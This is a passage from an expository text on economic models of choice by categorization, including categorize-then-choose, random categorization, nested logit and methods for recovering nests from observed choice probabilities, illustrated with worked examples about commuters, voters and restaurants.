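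Passing the test doesn't reveal the categories either. To prove that Weak WARP is sufficient, Manzini and Mariotti build categories from the choices themselves. For each menu, they group the chosen option with everything it beats in pairwise choices, and rank this group above the group of options that beat the chosen one. The members of such a group need not resemble one another. The preference between single options is unique, since it must match the pairwise choices, but many sets of categories can fit the same data.

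The rationalization model of Cherepanov, Feddersen and Sandroni also leads to Weak WARP, but through a different procedure. A person has several reasons, each of which ranks some or all of the options. She considers an option only if at least one reason ranks it above everything else on the menu, and then chooses her favourite of the options she considers. When the data cover every menu, the two models fit exactly the same choices.

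### An experiment with payment plans

Manzini and Mariotti tested these conditions on 158 students at the University of Trento, who chose among plans for receiving 48 euros over nine months. One set had four plans with three instalments each. The increasing plan paid 8, 16 and 24 euros, the decreasing plan 24, 16 and 8, the constant plan 16 each time, and the "jump" plan 8, 8 and 32. A second set had the same four patterns in two instalments. Each student chose from every menu of two, three or four plans within each set, making 22 choices in total. The experimenters paid 102 of the students according to one of their choices, drawn at random. The other 56 made hypothetical choices for a flat fee of 5 euros.

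A student counts as consistent with a model only if the choices from both sets fit it:

| Model | Paid choices | Hypothetical choices |
|---|---|---|
| Utility maximization | 47.1% | 60.7% |
| Rational shortlist method | 50.0% | 60.7% |
| Categorize-then-choose | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Categorize-then-choose, no pairwise circles | 65.7% | 82.1% |
| Rationalization | 71.6% | 85.7% |
| Rationalization, preference without circles | 71.6% | 85.7% |

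The rational shortlist method, proposed earlier by the same economists, also filters before choosing, but its filter compares single options instead of categories. It hardly improves on utility maximization here, because it can explain pairwise circles but only 16.7% of the paid students had any. At least once, 50% of them rejected a plan on a larger menu even though they had picked it over each of its rivals in pairs. Pairwise comparisons alone would not have revealed this inconsistency.

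A permissive model will fit more people whether or not it is true. To allow for this, Manzini and Mariotti subtract the share of all possible answer patterns that a model permits from the share of students it fits. Utility maximization permits about one pattern in 750,000, and categorize-then-choose without circles permits 2.3%. They give 18.9% for the full categorize-then-choose model because they miscalculate one product in their count, 4 × 3 × 9 × 4 × 8, as 5,184 instead of 3,456. The correct share is 12.4%. The correction doesn't change the order of the models. For the paid students, the resulting scores are 0.63 for categorize-then-choose without circles, 0.59 for the full version and 0.47 for utility maximization.

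Random answering is easy to rule out, but a fixed ranking with an occasional mistake is harder. A student might have a fixed ranking of the four plans and make a single mistake on the eleven menus of one set. If the mistake is on the pair of plans she likes least, her choices still fit some ranking, so the mistake doesn't show. A mistake on any of the other ten menus violates WARP, but it also violates Weak WARP only on the three menus that contain her favourite and two other plans. On the remaining seven, a mistake makes a utility maximizer look like someone who categorizes. In the experiment, 39 of the 76 students who failed WARP passed Weak WARP, and mistakes could well explain this. The experimenters could have checked whether the inconsistencies recurred by having each student answer the same menus several times.

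Manzini and Mariotti (2006), in *Two-Stage Boundedly Rational Choice Procedures*, reported that the large majority of individuals fit one of their procedures and did not fit utility maximization. The 2008 figures, which supersede that paper, support a weaker claim. Of the 158 students, 121 fit categorize-then-choose, but 82 of these also fit utility maximization. Only 39, a quarter of the sample, fit categorize-then-choose but not utility maximization.

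### Drawing a category at random

Categorize-then-choose assigns one fixed choice to each menu, while people often vary. Aguiar (2016), in *Random Categorization and Bounded Rationality*, gives the filter a random element. On each occasion the chooser draws a category, with a probability that doesn't depend on the menu, and takes the best available member. If the menu contains no member of that category, she takes a default, such as buying nothing. Write m(D) for the probability of drawing category D. Then

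p(a, A) = sum of m(D) over every category D that contains a and contains nothing in A that is better than a

Aguiar's example is an election. All voters agree that candidate Ames is better than Bell and Bell better than Cole (the names are added here), but each voter considers only some of the candidates. One sixth vote by region and consider Ames and Bell, four sixths vote by ethnic group and consider Bell and Cole, and one sixth vote by religion and consider only Cole. The default is to abstain. The formula gives the result of every possible election:

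| Running | Ames | Bell | Cole | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1/6 | | | 5/6 |
| Bell | | 5/6 | | 1/6 |
| Cole | | | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Ames, Bell | 1/6 | 4/6 | | 1/6 |
| Ames, Cole | 1/6 | | 5/6 | 0 |
| Bell, Cole | | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| All three | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | 0 |

An analyst who has this table but knows nothing about the voters can recover the utility order, because a new option takes choices only from worse ones. When Ames joins Bell, Bell's share falls from 5/6 to 4/6, so Ames is better than Bell. When Bell joins Cole, Cole's share falls from 5/6 to 1/6, so Bell is better than Cole. Ames never affects Cole's share, since no voter considers both, so the analyst can rank those two only because each can be compared with Bell.

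The abstentions reveal the categories. Voters abstain when nobody they consider is running, so the 1/6 who abstain from a race between Ames and Bell must consider only Cole or nobody at all. No one abstains when all three run, which rules out "nobody". The category {Cole} therefore has probability 1/6. When Ames runs alone, the 5/6 who abstain must consider Bell, Cole or both. We have already assigned 1/6 to Cole alone, and the category {Bell} has probability zero because no one abstains from a race between Ames and Cole. That leaves 4/6 for {Bell, Cole}. In general,

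m(D) = sum over every subset B of D of (−1)^k × p(default, all options outside B)

where k is the number of members of D that are missing from B.

This takes a lot of data. The analyst needs the choice probabilities for every menu, and ten options make 1,023 menus. She must also observe the default, so surveys that force people to pick one of two options are not enough. Since any change in a share counts as evidence of preference, she has to measure shares precisely. Detecting a change from 50% to 60% with reasonable reliability takes roughly 400 choices from each of the two menus.

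Aguiar also rules out ties, so his model cannot describe a commuter who is indifferent between the red bus and the blue bus. Adding either bus to the menu takes riders from the other, and by Aguiar's rule each would then have to be better than the other. If the commuter likes the red bus even slightly more, the model predicts that she will never take the blue one while the red one runs. Regularity holds in this model too. Aguiar proposes an extension that can violate it by giving some categories negative weights, which he interprets as avoidance. However, a negative weight cannot be the frequency with which someone considers a category.

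### When losing shows that an option is worse

Suppose a visitor's preferences are not circular. When offered two restaurants at a time, she chooses the taqueria over both Italian restaurants and the trattoria over the pizzeria, but from the full list she chooses the trattoria. Manzini and Mariotti infer her welfare from the pairwise choices, where their filter cannot operate. On this reading, the taqueria is best for her, and she passed it over on the full list only because she had filtered it out. By contrast, her rejection of the pizzeria on the full list is evidence of preference, because she kept it after filtering and compared it with the trattoria.

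She can therefore gain from having fewer options. If the hotel drops the pizzeria from its list, she switches to the taqueria. Manzini and Mariotti prove that, in their model, removing an option the person would not have chosen never leaves her with something she likes less. A seller can exploit the reverse case by completing a category with a product that nobody wants.

Other economists would read the same four choices differently. In the rationalization model, the visitor might choose the trattoria over the pizzeria only because she cannot justify choosing the pizzeria. To conclude that she prefers x to y, an analyst must see her choose x from the pair and y from a larger menu that includes x. The second choice shows that she could have justified choosing y from the pair. Bernheim and Rangel assume no particular choice procedure. They count x as better than y if she sometimes chooses x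 when y is available and never chooses y when x is available.

| Pair | Categorize-then-choose | Rationalization | Bernheim and Rangel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taqueria, trattoria | Taqueria better | Taqueria better | No ranking |
| Trattoria, pizzeria | Trattoria better | No ranking | Trattoria better |
| Taqueria, pizzeria | Taqueria better | No ranking | Taqueria better |

Rationalization ranks exactly the pair that Bernheim and Rangel do not rank. They treat the visitor's reversal as a contradiction, while in the rationalization model it is the only proof that she considered both restaurants. Manzini and Mariotti suggest using the rationalization model where people have conflicting motives and their own model where the choice is complex. Following this suggestion requires knowing something about the person besides her choices, because her choices fit both models equally well.

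In Aguiar's model, even a choice between two options can mislead. Cole beats Ames five votes to one, although every voter thinks Ames is better. If an analyst fits Bradley–Terry scores to the three two-candidate races, leaving out abstentions, Bell comes first and Cole second. Ames, the best candidate, comes last because few voters consider him.

### Is the filter itself a preference?

One could object that a voter who considers only candidates of her own religion may care more about religion than about anything else, and that it seems odd to tell her she really prefers Ames. This objection can be made precise, because Aguiar proves that every data set his model generates also fits a random utility model. Suppose that one sixth of voters rank Ames first, then Bell, then abstaining, then Cole. Four sixths rank Bell first, then Cole, then abstaining, then Ames. The last sixth would vote for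 Cole or abstain. These rankings produce every number in the table above, but most of the voters would rather abstain than vote for Ames.

The same objection applies to elimination by aspects. Kohli and Jedidi derive that model by assuming that a person uses aspects in order of their utility to her at the moment of choice. If she uses "Beethoven" first, that is presumably because she wants to hear Beethoven.

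Manzini and Mariotti can reply that a real preference for a category should also affect choices between two options. A vegetarian refuses the steak whether the menu has two dishes or twenty. But the visitor happily eats at the taqueria when the trattoria is the only alternative, so her rule about Italian food looks like a way to shorten a long list. This reply answers the simple version of the objection but doesn't help with Aguiar's voters, whose filter also operates in two-candidate races.

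Even for the visitor it isn't decisive. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, study people who apply several criteria in order of importance and ignore small differences on each. One of their examples has the same pattern as our first visitor's circular choices. With restaurants filled in, her criteria could be:

| Criterion, most important first | Trattoria | Pizzeria | Taqueria |
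|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Neutral | Good | Bad |
| Food | Good | Bad | Neutral |
| Price | Bad | Good | Good |

At each step she discards a bad option if a good one is available. A neutral option is not discarded and does not cause another to be discarded. On the full list, she first drops the taqueria because she judges it clearly worse than the pizzeria on distance, which matters most to her, and then drops the pizzeria for its food. Between the taqueria and the trattoria, neither distance nor food differs enough, so she chooses the taqueria for its price. Her choices match the earlier table on every menu, but cuisine plays no part in them.

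We could find out which visitor we have by changing the restaurants and not just the menus. Suppose the taqueria moves next door to the hotel. A visitor who goes by distance, food and price no longer has a reason to discard it at the first step, and will now choose it from the full list. A visitor who skips the Mexican restaurants on a long list won't notice the move.

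## Choosing a category first and an item second

In the models below, a person first picks a category at random, with some categories more likely than others, and then picks an item from it. No category is ruled out beforehand, whereas a filter discards some categories entirely. The probability of choosing an item is the probability of choosing its category times the probability of choosing the item within that category. In an example from Sudano, a car buyer settles on a medium-priced city car with probability 0.8 and then picks a red 500 with probability 0.7, so she buys that car with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

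We can split any choice probabilities into two factors this way, for any grouping, so the multiplication alone rules nothing out. The models differ in their assumptions about how the two factors change when the menu changes.

### Nested logit

Nested logit uses the Luce model twice. It divides the options into categories that don't overlap, called nests. Write W for the total weight of a nest's available members. The person picks a nest with probability proportional to W raised to an exponent η (eta), and then picks an item with probability proportional to its own weight. If a belongs to nest i,

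p(a, A) = [W_i^η_i / (sum of W_j^η_j over every nest j with an option in A)] × [w(a) / W_i]

Take a train and two buses, all of weight 1, with the buses in one nest and the train alone in another. The train's nest is worth 1 whatever its exponent. The bus nest is worth 2^η:

| Exponent of the bus nest | Value of the bus nest | Train | Each bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 41% | 29% |
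| 0.1 | 1.07 | 48% | 26% |
| Close to 0 | Close to 1 | Close to 50% | Close to 25% |

An exponent of 1 gives the Luce model, and an exponent near zero gives Debreu's pattern, in which adding a second bus doesn't change the probability of taking the train. With only one bus running, the commuter is equally likely to take the bus or the train at every exponent, since 1^η = 1. An analyst who sees choices from both menus can therefore infer η from the change in odds. If the odds of bus against train rise from 1 to 1.41 when the total weight of the buses doubles, then 2^η = 1.41 and η is 0.5.

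Suppose one bus is comfortable and the other shabby, with weights of 4 and 1, and keep the exponent at 0.5. Between the two buses, the commuter picks the comfortable one four times in five. Against the train, the comfortable bus has a value of 4^0.5 = 2 and is chosen two times in three, while the shabby bus has a value of 1 and is chosen half the time. The comfortable bus is therefore four times as attractive as the shabby one in a direct comparison, but only twice as attractive when each is compared with the train. An analyst who pools comparisons within nests and across them will mix these two scales. The choices also fail the loop test for Bradley–Terry scores, with products of 2/15 in one direction and 1/15 in the other, so pairwise data can reveal a nest if its members are unequal.

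Transport planners use the model to forecast where new passengers will come from. TFResource's *Nested Logit Model*, a chapter of an online course, imagines a city where 65% of people drive alone, 15% share a car, 10% take the bus and 10% take light rail. An improvement then raises light rail's share to 19%. The Luce column below is the chapter's own, and the other two put bus and light rail in one nest:

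| Percentage points lost by | Luce model | Exponent 0.5 | Exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Sharing a car | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Bus | 1.0 | 3.3 | 5.2 |

The choice of model matters a lot if the city is paying for the improvement to get cars off the road. TFResource reports that most new rail passengers come from buses and shared cars, which the Luce model gets badly wrong.

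### The same formula without any sorting

The nested logit formula follows from assumptions about someone who compares every option directly and never thinks about categories, though it can also be read as describing someone who picks a nest and then looks inside it.

The Luce model follows if each option's utility gets a separate random disturbance on each occasion. TFResource derives nested logit by letting options in the same nest share part of their disturbance. The shared part stands for things the analyst hasn't measured, such as the lack of privacy on public transport. On a morning when our commuter especially wants privacy, both buses become less appealing. She still compares all three vehicles and takes the one with the highest utility that day.

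The exponent η determines how much of the variance the buses share. Each bus's own disturbance accounts for η² of the total variance, and the shared part accounts for the remaining 1 − η², which is three quarters when η is 0.5. A second bus with an independent disturbance gives the commuter another chance of finding a bus she likes that morning. When the disturbances are nearly the same, she will usually like both buses or neither, so adding the second rarely changes whether she takes the train.

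The logarithm of a nest's value, η × log W, is called the logsum term. On this account, it is the utility that the commuter can expect from the best bus of the day, up to a constant. With two equal buses and an exponent of 0.5, it is 0.35 higher than with one.

Someone who chooses a category first and someone who compares every option produce the same choice probabilities on every menu, so a good fit is no evidence that people categorize. But we can infer different things from a single choice by each person, because only the one who compares every option has weighed the train against each bus.

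### When the exponent is above 1

With an exponent of 2, the second bus raises the value of the bus nest from 1 to 4. The train's share falls from 50% to 20%, which is lower than the Luce model predicts. The buses still compete with each other, but together they attract people whom neither would attract alone. Kovach and Tserenjigmid interpret this to mean that the options in the nest are complements. For example, a commuter might avoid buses when there is only one, because missing it means a long wait, but start using them when there are two.

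Regularity may then fail. In the example so far it holds, because the red bus drops from 50% to 40% when the blue bus arrives. But it fails if the train has a weight of 4 and an exponent of 1. With only the red bus running, it gets 1/(1 + 4) = 20% of the trips. With both buses running, the bus nest gets 4/(4 + 4) = 50%, so adding the blue bus raises the red bus's share to 25%. In general, a small addition to a nest raises the existing members' shares whenever the nest's exponent times the share of choices going outside the nest is more than 1. This can't happen at exponents of 1 or below, because the outside share is always less than 1.

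Economists disagree about what to do with such an estimate. TFResource recommends rejecting the model, because the shared part of the disturbance would need a negative variance. Kovach and Tserenjigmid allow any positive exponent. They cite two studies that reported exponents above 1, a 1987 study of telephone use by Train, McFadden and Ben-Akiva and a study of product bundles. They also note that an exponent above 1 can still be consistent with random utility for some values of the weights, although the usual derivation no longer works.

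Whether an analyst restricts a nested logit's exponents to between 0 and 1 can determine which categories the analyst ends up with. Kohli and Jedidi (2017), in *Relation Between EBA and Nested Logit Models*, analysed how 210 people travelled between Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. A nested logit that separated public transport (bus and train) from private travel (in their grouping, car and plane) fitted better than one that separated ground travel from air, but its exponents were above 1. When they restricted the exponents to between 0 and 1, the public–private model did no better than the Luce model, and they continued with the ground–air grouping. If complementarity is a real possibility, they chose that grouping because of the theory and only partly because of the data.

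### Freeing the value of the nest

Nested logit ties the value of a nest to the summed weights of its members. Nested stochastic choice, the generalization that Kovach and Tserenjigmid propose, cuts this tie. The value of a nest can be any function v of the members available:

p(a, A) = [v(members of nest i in A) / (sum of v over all the nests in A)] × [w(a) / W_i]

The broader model keeps two properties of nested logit. The odds between two members of a nest are the same on every menu, and the odds between options in different nests don't depend on what a third nest contains. Kovach and Tserenjigmid show that these properties describe the broader model, though textbooks often use them to describe nested logit. Nested logit also assumes that better contents always make a nest more attractive, in the particular way its exponent allows.

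They give three examples of what this assumption excludes. In the first, the value of a nest is a constant plus a multiple of its members' summed weights, so a traveller might value going by train whatever the service. In the second, the exponent changes once a nest has more than a certain number of members. For example, a shopper may easily tell three olive oils apart but struggle to distinguish ten. In the third, the value of a nest depends only on its most noticeable member, as when a very expensive handbag on display brings people into a shop to buy the ordinary ones.

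The extra freedom helps with the pen experiment described earlier, in which adding a worse pen raised the nice pen's share from 36% to 46%. If the pens form a nest, the odds of choosing the nest over the money rose from 0.56 to 0.92, although the worse pen got only 2% of choices and so added about 4% to the nest's total weight. Nested logit can reproduce these figures only with an exponent of about 12. Nested stochastic choice can reproduce them by assigning a higher value to the pair of pens. It still makes the testable prediction that people offered just the two pens would choose the nice one 23 times as often as the other.

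### Choosing before looking

Sudano's stochastic choice with categorization loosens one stage and tightens the other. Write ω for a rule that gives the probability of each category and σ for a rule that gives the probability of each item within a category. If a belongs to category i,

p(a, A) = ω(i, categories present in A) × σ_i(a, members of i in A)

Neither rule has to follow the Luce model, so the odds between two items in a category can change when a third member joins them. Sudano expects such changes within categories because people compare similar items closely. Suppose car a has better quality than car b but uses more fuel. Adding a car that is worse than a in both quality and price may draw buyers to a (the attraction effect). Adding one with superb quality and terrible fuel economy may also draw buyers to a, because a then looks like a compromise. Nested logit and nested stochastic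 choice exclude both effects within a nest.

In this model, ω can depend only on which categories are present, not on what they contain. The pens show an attraction effect, but they can't be a category in this model, because adding the worse pen reduced the share choosing the money from 64% to 52%. The model allows an attraction effect only when it doesn't change the share choosing any option outside the category.

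| Model | What determines the chance of a category | Odds between two members of a category |
|---|---|---|
| Nested logit | Summed weights of its available members, raised to a power | Fixed |
| Nested stochastic choice | Any value assigned to its available members | Fixed |
| Stochastic choice with categorization | Which categories are present | May depend on other members, but not on outside options |

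Nested logit approaches Sudano's model as its exponents go to zero, because every nest then has a value of 1 regardless of its contents. The two broader models also overlap whenever a nest has the same value whichever of its members are available and the choice within it follows the Luce model.

Sudano offers a weaker version in which the whole menu can affect the first stage. This version includes all the models in the table, as well as the Luce model. In one of her examples, each category has a value equal to the number of its available members raised to a power β. If β is −1, adding a second bus reduces the buses' joint share from a half to a third, as it might for someone who finds too many options off-putting. If β is 1, the share rises to two thirds. The drawback of this generality is that a very wide range of behaviour fits the model.

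As with nested logit, a fit to Sudano's stricter model doesn't prove that anyone sorts options into categories. She proves that the model's choices are consistent with random utility exactly when the choices at both stages are. The choices of Debreu's commuter meet this condition. We could describe him as having a complete ranking of all three vehicles that can change from day to day but always puts both buses above the train or both below it.

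### Does a better item attract people to its category?

The main disagreement between these models is about the first stage. Suppose the commuter has been splitting evenly between the train and the shabby bus when the comfortable bus arrives. She prefers it to the shabby one four times in five. The models predict:

| | Train | Shabby bus | Comfortable bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luce model | 17% | 17% | 67% |
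| Nested logit, exponent 0.5 | 31% | 14% | 55% |
| Stochastic choice with categorization | 50% | 10% | 40% |

In nested logit, a good bus attracts people who would otherwise take the train, but in Sudano's model it can attract only people who would otherwise take the other bus, because commuters commit to a category before looking at the options in it.

Nested logit seems right for a station where one board lists every departure. A traveller who sees a new express coach on the board has no reason to ignore it because she usually takes the train. Sudano's assumption seems right for someone choosing between two covered food markets whose stalls she can't see from the street. If an excellent noodle stall opens in one, it changes what she eats when she goes in, but it can't bring her in if she doesn't know about it. After a few good lunches she will probably go there more often. The same person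 might fit Sudano's model in the first week and nested logit a month later. An experimenter could check this by announcing one new stall outside its market and opening another stall without notice.

The main mistake to avoid when inferring preferences is fitting nested logit to someone who chooses a category before seeing the items in it. Suppose the commuter still takes the bus on 50% of her trips after the comfortable bus is introduced. Nested logit can match this only with an exponent η close to zero. On the correlated-utility reading, the difference in utility between the buses is η × log 4, so it is also close to zero. The analyst would conclude that comfort hardly matters to her compared with whatever determines her choice between bus and train, even though she may care a great deal about comfort and not have known that a comfortable bus was running.

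### Back to elimination by aspects

Elimination by aspects is another way to get these numbers. In 1979 Tversky and Sattath proposed a special case called a preference tree, in which the aspects branch without overlapping. Both buses have the aspect "bus", each has its own colour, and the train shares nothing with them. Kohli and Jedidi prove that, for a given set of options, every nested logit model has a preference tree with the same choice probabilities, and vice versa. Batley and Daly had already shown this for three options in *On the equivalence between elimination-by-aspects and generalised extreme value models of choice* (2006).

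For example, suppose "train" has a weight of 1, "bus" 0.586 and each colour 0.414, for a total of 2.414. The commuter draws "train" first 41.4% of the time and each colour 17.2% of the time. In the remaining 24.3% of cases she draws "bus" and then picks either colour with equal probability, so each bus gets 17.2 + 12.1 = 29.3%. These are exactly the nested logit shares at an exponent of 0.5, and the two models also agree on all the pairs.

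The two models no longer match when a green bus is added. Nested logit gives the train 1/(1 + √3) = 36.6%, while the tree, with another 0.414 for the new colour, gives it 35.4%. We could restore the match by lowering the weight of "bus" to 0.49, but there is no psychological reason why an aspect should lose weight because one more option has it. Batley and Daly met the same difficulty in the opposite direction. When they translated a tree into nested logit, the term for the nest depended on the weights of its individual members.

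Kovach and Tserenjigmid call elimination by aspects "disjoint from nested logit", while Kohli and Jedidi call nested logit equivalent to a special case of elimination by aspects. These statements seem to conflict partly because the two papers compare the models differently. Kohli and Jedidi match the models on one menu of options at a time. Kovach and Tserenjigmid require the same parameters to work on every menu, and then the models generally differ. "Disjoint" is still too strong, because both models fit the example with two equal buses on every menu.

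The difference is also hard to detect. Telling 36.6% from 35.4% would take about 12,000 choices from the four-option menu. According to Batley and Daly, McFadden compared the two models on simple trees in 1981 and judged them indistinguishable for practical purposes. Batley and Daly add that when two theories predict the same probabilities, researchers need evidence other than choice experiments to decide between them.

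The Australian travel data show how far the interpretations can diverge. When Kohli and Jedidi used only the overall popularity of each mode, the two models fitted equally well, as the theorem says they should. They then added travel times, costs and other details, using a simple formula in each model. The simple versions are no longer equivalent:

| | Nested logit | Preference tree |
|---|---|---|
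| Correct predictions for choices left out of the estimation | 70.3% | 81.6% |
| Trips chosen directly from all four modes | 28% | 56% |
| Predicted gain for the train if it becomes 10% faster | 3.6 points | 8.4 points |

The shares in the middle row are sums of the paper's detailed figures, since its subtotals contain small errors. In the nested logit, everyone except air travellers chooses ground travel before choosing a train, bus or car, whereas in the preference tree many people choose one of these directly.

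The tree predicts better here, but this doesn't show that travellers eliminate by aspects. Kohli and Jedidi show that a nested logit could fit just as well if its exponents could vary with travel time and the other details. They conclude that fit and predictions can't show which process people use. Tversky and Sattath suspected that the process depends on the decision. People choosing a film or a restaurant can start from any feature they like, while a traveller often has to choose between train and plane before they can look at a timetable. A booking site's browsing records would be more informative than the bookings alone, because they would show whether someone who bought a plane ticket had looked at any trains.

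## Recovering the categories from observed choices

Analysts usually know only which menus people faced and what they chose, not how they browsed, so they have to guess the categories. Kovach and Tserenjigmid point out that several guesses can look equally reasonable. A researcher studying car purchases might group cars by brand, body type or country of origin, and people looking for a flat may divide a city into neighbourhoods that only they recognise. But if people do choose by category, how their choices change across menus should reveal the categories.

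### Options whose odds never change

Kovach and Tserenjigmid apply IIA to one pair at a time. They call two options revealed similar if the ratio of their choice probabilities is the same in every menu that contains both. Take the commuter who splits evenly between any two of the red bus, the blue bus and the train, but takes each bus 25% of the time and the train 50% when all three run:

| Pair | Odds when only these two run | Odds when all three run | Revealed similar? |
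|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus, blue bus | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Red bus, train | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| Blue bus, train | 1 | 0.5 | No |

The buses form one group and the train stands alone. The analyst needs to know nothing about the vehicles to work this out.

Judging options in pairs doesn't always sort them into separate groups. Suppose a diner splits evenly between soup and salad and between salad and pasta, picks soup over pasta two times in three, and picks each dish a third of the time when all three are on the menu. Salad is then similar to both soup and pasta, but soup and pasta aren't similar to each other, because the odds between them fall from 2:1 to 1:1 when salad is added. Salad would have to share a group with both soup and pasta, even though those two can't share a group with each other.

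An axiom called Independence of Symmetric Alternatives rules this out. Under the axiom, adding an option x to a menu that contains a and b must not change the odds of choosing a over b if x is revealed similar to both of them or to neither. The diner violates the axiom because salad is similar to both soup and pasta, but adding it changes the odds between them.

The axiom makes the groups a partition because any two groups that share a member must be one group. Suppose a is similar to x and x is similar to b, and take any menu that contains a and b. If x is also on the menu, the odds of a against b equal the odds of a against x times the odds of x against b, neither of which changes from menu to menu. If x is not on the menu, then by the axiom adding it would not change the odds of a against b, so they must already equal the same product. The odds are the same in both cases, so a is similar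 to b.

The "or to neither" part of the axiom keeps a third nest from affecting the odds between options in two others, as in nested logit. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, if at least three options are all dissimilar from one another, choices satisfy the axiom exactly when they fit nested stochastic choice, which generalizes nested logit by letting a nest have any value. The nests are then unique. The commuter's options form only two groups. For such cases, Kovach and Tserenjigmid replace the "or to neither" part with a modified version of the loop condition for pairwise choices.

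Three options can be enough to reject the model, because at least one pair among them must keep the same odds when the third option is added. In Sudano's example, a person picks a and b equally often when choosing between them, picks c over b two times in three, and picks a over c three times in four. When all three are available, she picks c 71% of the time, b 17% and a 12.5%. The odds change for every pair, so no set of nests can fit these choices.

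The test also groups options that stand alone into one nest. Suppose the commuter can also drive, and she sees nothing in common between the car and the train. The two buses form a nest, so adding or removing a bus changes the car's share and the train's share in the same proportion. The odds between car and train therefore never change, so the test puts them in one nest. This doesn't affect predictions, because a nest with an exponent of 1 gives the same probabilities as two separate options. But we can't conclude from it that she sees the car and the train as the same kind of thing.

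### Finding the nests in noisy data

Observed shares are never exact, so the odds between two buses will vary a little even if the buses do share a nest. Kovach and Tserenjigmid therefore measure the distance between two options by how much the logarithm of their odds changes from menu to menu, squaring the changes and averaging them. Suppose a survey gives these percentages:

| Menu | Red bus | Blue bus | Train |
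|---|---|---|---|
| Red bus, blue bus | 52 | 48 | |
| Red bus, train | 49 | | 51 |
| Blue bus, train | | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 24 | 27 | 49 |

The squared change is 0.04 for the two buses, 0.36 for the blue bus and the train, and 0.45 for the red bus and the train. The analyst doesn't know in advance how small a distance must be to count as similarity, so she tries every threshold:

- Up to 0.04, all three options are separate.
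- Between 0.04 and 0.36, the buses are together and the train is alone.
- Between 0.36 and 0.45, the blue bus goes with both the red bus and the train, but those two don't go with each other. This is not a partition, so she discards it.
- Above 0.45, all three are in one group.

That leaves three candidates. There are never more candidates than options, because raising the threshold can only merge groups, and n separate options allow at most n − 1 merges before everything is in one group. With ten options, the analyst compares at most ten of the 115,975 possible partitions.

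She then scores each candidate by adding two averages. The first measures how much the odds between members of the same proposed nest change across menus. The second measures how much the odds between two proposed nests change when only the contents of other nests differ. Without noise, the true nests would score zero.

The score needs both averages. If every option has its own nest, no nest contains a pair whose odds could change, so the within-nest average is automatically zero. The between-nest average detects the mistake, because the odds of red bus against train change when the blue bus, which this structure puts in a separate nest, starts running. In the survey above, the structure with the two buses together has the lowest score. Kovach and Tserenjigmid prove that, given suitable menus, the procedure eventually finds the true nests as the number of choices from each menu grows. The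 analyst does not have to estimate a weight or an exponent.

They also tested the procedure in a simulation with six options in two nests of three. They generated random choice probabilities that fit these nests, added a random error between zero and a fixed maximum to each one, and rescaled them to add up to 1:

| Largest possible error | Trials | Correct nests found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.035 (four settings) | 1,600 | 1,600 |
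| 0.05 | 400 | 395 |
| 0.075 | 400 | 391 |

These are good results, but the simulated analyst has a lot of data. By a rough calculation, even the largest errors in the simulation are about as big as the sampling error from 500 to 1,200 choices per menu. Six options make 57 menus of two or more, so a real analyst would need tens of thousands of choices to do as well. The simulated choices also came from a person who has nests, which may not be true of a real person. The procedure picks the best candidate even if none is good, so the analyst should also check how far the winning score is from zero.

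### Sudano's two conditions

Sudano tests a whole set of options at once. Her two conditions for a category are C-Independence, which means that options outside the set don't change the odds of choosing one member over another, and C-Neutrality, which means that once one member is available, adding more doesn't change any outside option's share.

Single options and the set of all options automatically count as categories, so she calls a category non-trivial if it has at least two members and excludes at least one option. Her main theorem is that a person's choices fit her model, in which people choose a category before looking inside it, exactly when there is at least one non-trivial category.

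Finding one category is enough because the analyst can treat every remaining option as a category of its own. C-Independence then fixes how the person chooses within the category, and C-Neutrality ensures that the category's chance of being chosen doesn't depend on which of its members are available. The requirement is also weak, since a shopper who groups just two of a hundred products fits the model.

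Categories in this sense can't partly overlap. Suppose a buyer treats both "small cars" and "Italian cars" as categories, and a Ferrari becomes available while she is choosing between a small Toyota and a small Fiat. The Fiat already represents Italian cars, so under C-Neutrality the Toyota's share can't change. The Ferrari's share must come entirely from the Fiat's, which raises the odds of Toyota against Fiat. But the Ferrari isn't a small car, so under C-Independence those odds can't change. Both requirements can hold only if the Ferrari is never chosen, and the model rules this out by giving every available option some chance.

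Any two categories are therefore either separate or one inside the other, as red wine is inside wine. So there is a unique coarsest partition, made up of the largest non-trivial categories and any options left over. Every other partition that fits the model splits these categories further.

### A case where the tests disagree

A member of a car-sharing club decides each morning how to get to work. She can cycle, take the tram or book a car, and she is equally likely to choose any of the three that are available. If she decides on a car, she opens the club's app. It lists a cheap model, a middling one and a luxury one. She splits evenly between any two of them, but when she sees all three, the middling one looks like a sensible compromise and she picks it half the time:

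| Menu | Bicycle | Tram | Cheap car | Middling car | Luxury car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two cars | | | 50% each if available | 50% each if available | 50% each if available |
| All three cars | | | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Bicycle, cheap car | 50% | | 50% | | |
| Bicycle, cheap and middling cars | 50% | | 25% | 25% | |
| Bicycle, tram, cheap car | 33% | 33% | 33% | | |
| Everything | 33% | 33% | 10% | 17% | 7% |

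The two methods give opposite answers. Under Sudano's conditions, the three cars form a category because adding the bicycle or the tram doesn't change the odds between cars, and adding a second or third car doesn't change how often she cycles. The bicycle and the tram don't form a category, because adding the tram to a menu with the bicycle and a car reduces the car's share from a half to a third.

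Under revealed similarity, however, no two of the cars belong in the same category, because the odds of choosing one over the other change when the third car is added to the menu. The bicycle and the tram belong in the same category because she is equally likely to choose either from any menu that has both.

We know how she chooses, so we know Sudano's answer is right here. An analyst who checked Independence of Symmetric Alternatives would at least see that no set of nests fits her choices. The luxury car changes the odds between the other two cars although it is similar to neither, which violates the axiom. It would be a mistake to accept groups based on similarity without checking the axiom. The methods can also disagree when the axiom holds. In nested logit with ordinary exponents, a better bus draws people from the train, so the buses pass the similarity test but fail C-Neutrality.

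One could try to accommodate both by keeping only C-Independence. Sudano calls a set that satisfies it a weak category, and every nest is one. But weak categories need not partition the alternatives. In the car-sharing data, they include the cars, the bicycle–tram pair, the cars plus the bicycle, and the cars plus the tram. The last two overlap, and the condition gives the analyst no way to choose among the four.

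### When everyone shares the categories and the test still fails

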